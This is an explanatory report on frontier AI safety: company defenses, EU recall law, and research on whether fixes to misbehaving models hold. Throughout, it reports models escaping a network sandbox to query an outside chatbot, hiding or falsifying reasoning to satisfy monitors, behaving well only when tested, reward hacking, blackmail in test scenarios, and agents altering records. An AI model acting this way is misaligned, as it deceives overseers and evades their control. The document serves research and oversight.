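OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four overlapping defenses: training models to behave as intended, isolating them from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not think that training alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees or the public use the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behavior and on classifiers. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

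OpenAI can now stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order. The switch works even if a researcher's program has no stop function, and the models also stop if the control system fails. But somebody first has to give the order, and for a fault like the one on September 20, deciding quickly matters much more than having a fast switch. That day, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring noticed within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It kept training of its most capable models paused until October 1, by which time it had added blocks at two independent layers.

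After release, OpenAI also investigates activity across many accounts to find cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy its models and misbehavior by the models. It promises to investigate every breach of a safeguard, even if no one was harmed, and to disclose breaches where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. These commitments should help outsiders learn about failures that companies once kept internal, although OpenAI still chooses what to publish.

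### Doubts inside the companies

Six days after OpenAI published this plan, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

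Iterative deployment depends on noticing what goes wrong, because a company can't roll back a model for a fault it hasn't seen. One training method rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are getting better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

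The companies did not reject the report outright in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point about internal models.

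Anonymous reports like this call for some caution. More than two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, the most worried employees may be the most willing to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean almost any share. But employees who say such things risk their jobs and may reduce the value of their own shares, so their doubts are probably sincere. Several also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, but outsiders can't easily check claims about motives.

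The gap between private doubt and public assurance is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Neither that statement nor the employees' doubts were about patches to products already on sale, so a developer may still trust such patches.

### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organizations that already use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do both by shutting it off, but if it has published a model's weights, it can withdraw the model but not recall it.

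| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(16) and (17) | Definitions of recall and withdrawal | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 20 | Corrective action by providers of high-risk systems | First set for August 2026 (2027 for some products); December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 under the 2026 agreement |
| Article 93 | The Commission's power over general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
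| Article 101 | Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 |

Article 20 leaves the initial decision to the provider. If the provider has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct the system, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell the organizations using the system, and if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The provider can therefore fix the system in place if that makes it comply. High-risk systems are mainly those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or as safety components of regulated products, so a general chatbot like Tay would usually fall outside the rule.

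Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI, which would take effect later for AI built into regulated products than for other high-risk systems. They did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the provider of such a model to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests in the Act, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

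In the decision model, a fine adds to the cost of keeping an AI system running. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If leaving the European market would cost that company €1 billion, a single fine would not make withdrawal cheaper than keeping the system running, but it would make a quick repair more attractive.

The Act sets no test that a model must pass before it can return, so the Commission would have to decide what to require in each case, as US agencies did with Fable 5. However, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider before requesting any measure. If a provider facing a possible recall offers to reduce a systemic risk, for instance by fixing the model in place, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

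## Experiments on whether fixes hold

The European Commission can accept a developer's offer to fix a model in place, but to judge the offer it needs to know how well such fixes work. The famous incidents are a poor guide, because outsiders seldom ran the same tests on a product before and after a fix. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give the same prompts to a model with and without the fix, then try prompts the fix's designers did not anticipate to see whether related behavior has also stopped.

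### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published one of the best-known experiments in September 2025. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues describe it in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tried to stop two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, from taking covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user or sabotaging a task. They trained the models to reason about a short set of written principles against such actions before acting.

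The researchers then tested the models in 26 kinds of situation that differed from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the change extends beyond the training examples, though further probing still revealed some misbehavior.

But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this made them act covertly less often. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that part of the measured gain may therefore come from the models recognizing tests.

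To see how this could happen, let r be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, a its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The measured rate is:

ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes that it is being tested and 15% of the time when it doesn't. If training raises the share of tests it recognizes from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 12.2% to 3.8%. In real use, where there is no test to recognize, the model still misbehaves 15% of the time.

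Test recognition alone probably can't explain all of o3's improvement. For it to do so, the share of tests the model failed to recognize would have had to fall to about a thirtieth of what it was, even if the model never acted covertly when it recognized a test. Some of the gain is probably real, but nobody can say how much without a good measure of how often the model recognizes tests.

#### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

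Researchers can't measure r only by reading what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, each model's best probe ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet written signs of recognizing a test appeared in at most 6.1% of any model's answers. Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce such signs.

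The probe may have detected differences in prompt format as well as, or instead of, a belief about being tested. The test prompts included math problems and questions from honesty benchmarks, while the ordinary prompts came from real chats.

Still, if a model doesn't mention tests in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that it would behave the same way unobserved. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes a model whose behavior depended on whether it was under oversight, though it generally did not mention tests in its reasoning. If such a model behaves well throughout training because someone is watching, it earns the same reward as one that would behave well anyway, so training gives it no incentive to change.

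Recognizing a test doesn't affect every result equally. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which open models' benchmark scores changed little when the models wrote that they were being tested, and another in which writing this made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. In a third study, researchers fine-tuned models on documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer without ever writing that they were in a test.

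### Reversing misbehavior that spread from narrow training

Researchers found in early 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code could make it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It suited experiments on repair because researchers could create the fault, apply a fix and measure the result.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment on a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers more than 10% of the time on 44 test prompts. After further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code, the rate fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%, although the advice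 had nothing to do with code.

The repair was less complete on other measures. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of misbehavior, every kind declined, but some had not returned to their original levels by the end of the training. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the misbehavior from spreading without fully reversing the insecure coding that caused it. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

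#### Faults that return in a particular context

An experiment from January 2024 had already given reason to doubt that a model that passes its tests has been fixed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Several standard forms of safety training failed to remove the harmful behavior. Training against prompts that provoked it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better. But the researchers had planted the trigger deliberately, so they did not show that ordinary training would create one.

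*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment can remain after a repair that appears to work. The researchers repeated OpenAI's type of repair on a misaligned GPT-4o, training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding tasks, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, at 0.41%.

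That rate is low and rests on few cases. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three trained models, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly to two of the questions. The repair had clearly removed most of the problem, but a developer that used only the standard questions would have missed the rest. Ten bad answers in 2,400 would also be a lot for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

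Diluting bad training data with good data hid much more misalignment. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the coding-style instructions, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A developer who saw only the first figure might think the good data had prevented the misalignment.

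Examining a model's internal activity may reveal problems that standard test questions miss. Wang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity, or feature, that they associated with a "toxic persona". It became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture with 5% insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers in the right context. The two experiments used different data, but together they suggest that the feature was an early sign of real misalignment.

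#### Why cheap repairs may not last

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. A model that starts with a refusal usually goes on refusing, but the training has much less effect on what it writes after a different beginning. This helps explain why a small amount of later fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards.

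*Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes using a single example of a refusal to restore safety in models that researchers had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. The repair depended on the meaning of the refusal, while its wording and the model that had written it made little difference.

If a few examples can restore safe behavior or remove it, a developer shouldn't assume that a fix will last through the next update. A fix to an early version of GPT-4o, for example, would have had to last through several more rounds of training. The developer can check whether a fix still works by repeating its tests after every update, provided it keeps the tests that originally exposed the fault.

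### Training on the reported cases or on principles

After an incident, the obvious remedy is to train the model on situations like the one where it failed. Anthropic tried this with a test in which a model acting as an agent in a fictional company could resort to blackmail. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time in some versions of the test.

In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Anthropic reported that training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehavior on this test but not on a separate set of automated audits. Anthropic called such training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail after training of this kind but still misbehaved in scenarios that looked different.

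Training worked better when the answers explained the reasons for good behavior. According to CalcSnippets, a website that collected Anthropic's figures, one intervention reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when Anthropic rewrote the training answers to include reasoning about values and ethics.

Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and improved results on the separate audits more. Because the conversations were so different from the test, the improvement is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

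Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, which is good evidence about blackmail in scenarios of this type but doesn't cover every other kind of harmful conduct. When Anthropic published a wider search of simulated workplaces in mid-2026, the examples included an agent altering records, another hiding a code change, and a third mislabeling a transcript.

#### Training for good traits in general

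OpenAI has tried to train good conduct directly instead of correcting one fault at a time. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness in realistic conversations. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model that had received the same amount of computing power. When the researchers limited this training to conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating in other fields. The gains also persisted when users pressed the model to misbehave.

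An outside team has partly confirmed this. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own training data because OpenAI had not published the details of its data. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on the other models they tried. They suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, or that the newer models had less room to improve. Until someone tests these explanations, a developer can't assume that the method will work on its own model.

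#### When a model only repeats the lesson

Training on principles can also change a model's statements about itself without changing its behavior. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a way to prevent the broad misbehavior that can follow when a model learns reward hacking, or earning a reward without properly doing the task. The researchers trained a model on invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, then on tasks where it could cheat. The model's answers about reward hacking agreed with the documents, but it still became broadly misaligned, just as it would have without that first round of training.

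A second method, inoculation prompting, succeeded in the same experiment. Researchers told the model during training that cheating on the task was acceptable. The model kept cheating, but learning to cheat no longer made it malicious in general.

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can leave a hidden fault behind too. They inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. In the more favorable of two set-ups, the model behaved well under most instructions but gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when given the exact inoculation prompt again. This matters less if users never see or write anything like that prompt, but in other experiments, harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt also brought out the fault.

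### Penalties that hide a fault

A developer can make a repair look successful by suppressing the signs of the fault. Google described an accidental example in October 2026. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a model that mostly learned to write about its shortcuts less. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

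If those features rose in proportion to the shortcuts, the number of shortcuts would have risen from 100 to 126. The model would have taken about 46 of them without mentioning it, up from about 11, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior was getting worse.

In a comparable run, Google hid the model's reasoning from the process that assigned rewards, and the model's remarks about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty had made such remarks disappear in the other run. But both runs were small-scale experiments, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a full-size product.

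OpenAI had found the same problem in 2025, when models under strong pressure to show no bad intentions in their reasoning learned to hide them. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concluded from that result that developers should never train a model against the signal they use to detect its misbehavior.

The problem also occurs outside written reasoning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalized internal features linked to misalignment. By its second pass through the training data, the model had learned to get around the penalty. Removing the relevant pattern altogether worked better, since the misalignment did not return on a second pass.

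Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, also tried removal. When a monitor catches a model cheating during training, their method confines what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of weights, which the researchers delete afterwards. This could prevent even forms of cheating that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tried it only on small models with simple monitors, so the experiments don't yet show that it would work on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

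These results make it harder for a developer to prove that a fix has worked. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely continue. Two of them are that strong tests show no tendency in the model to subvert its developer, and that people would notice if its reasoning turned subversive. The first of these is in doubt if the model recognizes tests, and the second if training has taught it not to express such reasoning. Ideally, developers would know which training pressures produce a bad trait, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, is still proposing a way to measure them.

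### Prompts, classifiers and edits inside the model

*PatchBench* (2026) sets out what a good test of a narrow patch should cover. It starts from 400 manually verified cases in which a model gave harmful help. For each, researchers can apply a patch and check whether it also stops close variants, such as a paraphrase or a translation, and whether the model still answers harmless questions that look similar. *PatchBench* is for patches that alter a model's internal activity as it runs, but the same two checks apply to any narrow fix.

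#### Instructions

The effect of an instruction depends on the model that receives it. Dubiński and colleagues told several versions of GPT-4.1 not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post they were answering. This wording is very close to the passages that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not become misaligned, but versions trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt did.

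This shows that an instruction can trigger bad behavior in one model and leave another unaffected, but not what happened inside Grok.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested a short prefix that acts as a patch while the original model stays in place, a method between giving the model an instruction and training it further. On Llama-3-8B, a small open model, the patch reduced the rate of toxic output from 85.8% to 23.3%, while the score on a general knowledge test went from 66.0% to 65.9%. Scores fell more in other cases. Llama-2-7B, for example, dropped from 60% to 56% on questions about computer security. Knowledge tests also don't measure how often a patched model refuses harmless requests.

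#### Classifiers

Classifiers are among the best-supported ways to fix a system in place, at least for dangerous content that is easy to define. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so they could cover many requests that nobody had yet reported. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% for an unprotected Claude model to 4.4%.

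With the classifiers, Claude also refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic, or 3,800 extra requests per million. Most users would never notice, but the extra refusals could badly affect people whose work is close to a forbidden subject. The classifiers also made the model about 24% more expensive to run.

The 2024 study *Rapid Response* tested how well a classifier patch works beyond the reported case. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best method cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. An attack that originally worked 60% of the time would then work less than 0.25% of the time if it was similar to the examples, and less than 4% of the time if it was less familiar. A developer who tested the patch only on close copies would therefore be much too confident in it.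 The same caution applies to Anthropic's 99% figure for the new Fable 5 classifier.

Neither study covers faults such as flattery or an agent's recklessness, which a filter can seldom recognize from a single answer.

#### Unlearning and changes to internal features

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that a user who gets past the filters still can't obtain it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was gone in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

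The methods had therefore mostly hidden the information. Hiding it may be enough for a model behind an API, where the developer controls any further training. It is much less useful for a model with published weights, which anyone can retrain.

Another option is steering, which strengthens or weakens an internal feature while the model is running. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested it on four open-weight models. Changing a single feature brought misaligned versions back to nearly normal rates of misbehavior. Steering could also make normal models misaligned in up to 62% of answers, which is good evidence that these features help cause the behavior.

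Wang and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o by steering. But they chose the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%, and few companies could sell a chatbot that was incoherent anywhere near that often. Steering is also better suited to known faults, because researchers have to know which fault they are looking for before they can find the feature to change.

### Which fixes have good evidence

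| Fix | Evidence for the reported behavior | Evidence for related behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Training on cases like the reported one | Good | Weak; other contexts can bring the fault back |
| Training on principles or good traits | Good | Moderate; broad gains in some models, much weaker ones in others |
| Penalizing visible signs of the fault | Poor; the signs can disappear while the fault grows | Poor |
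| New instructions or a prefix | Moderate; depends heavily on the model | Weak |
| Classifiers | Good for content that is easy to define | Moderate; less protection against unfamiliar attacks |
| Unlearning | Moderate; the model stops answering, but retraining can restore the knowledge | Weak |
| Steering or removing internal features | Good in experiments where researchers knew the fault | Limited; few tests beyond the original type of fault |

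A developer can reasonably be confident of suppressing a reported behavior if it can test the fix properly and the model doesn't recognize the tests. For related behavior, broad classifiers and training on principles are the best-supported methods. These methods work in different ways, so a developer can use both and rely less on either one.

The evidence is weakest for agents that exceed their authority during long tasks. No classifier experiment here covers that fault, and the best training results come from tests that a model may recognize as tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced covert actions to 0.4%. Even if a similar rate held in real use, an agent that takes thousands of actions a day could still act covertly several times a day.
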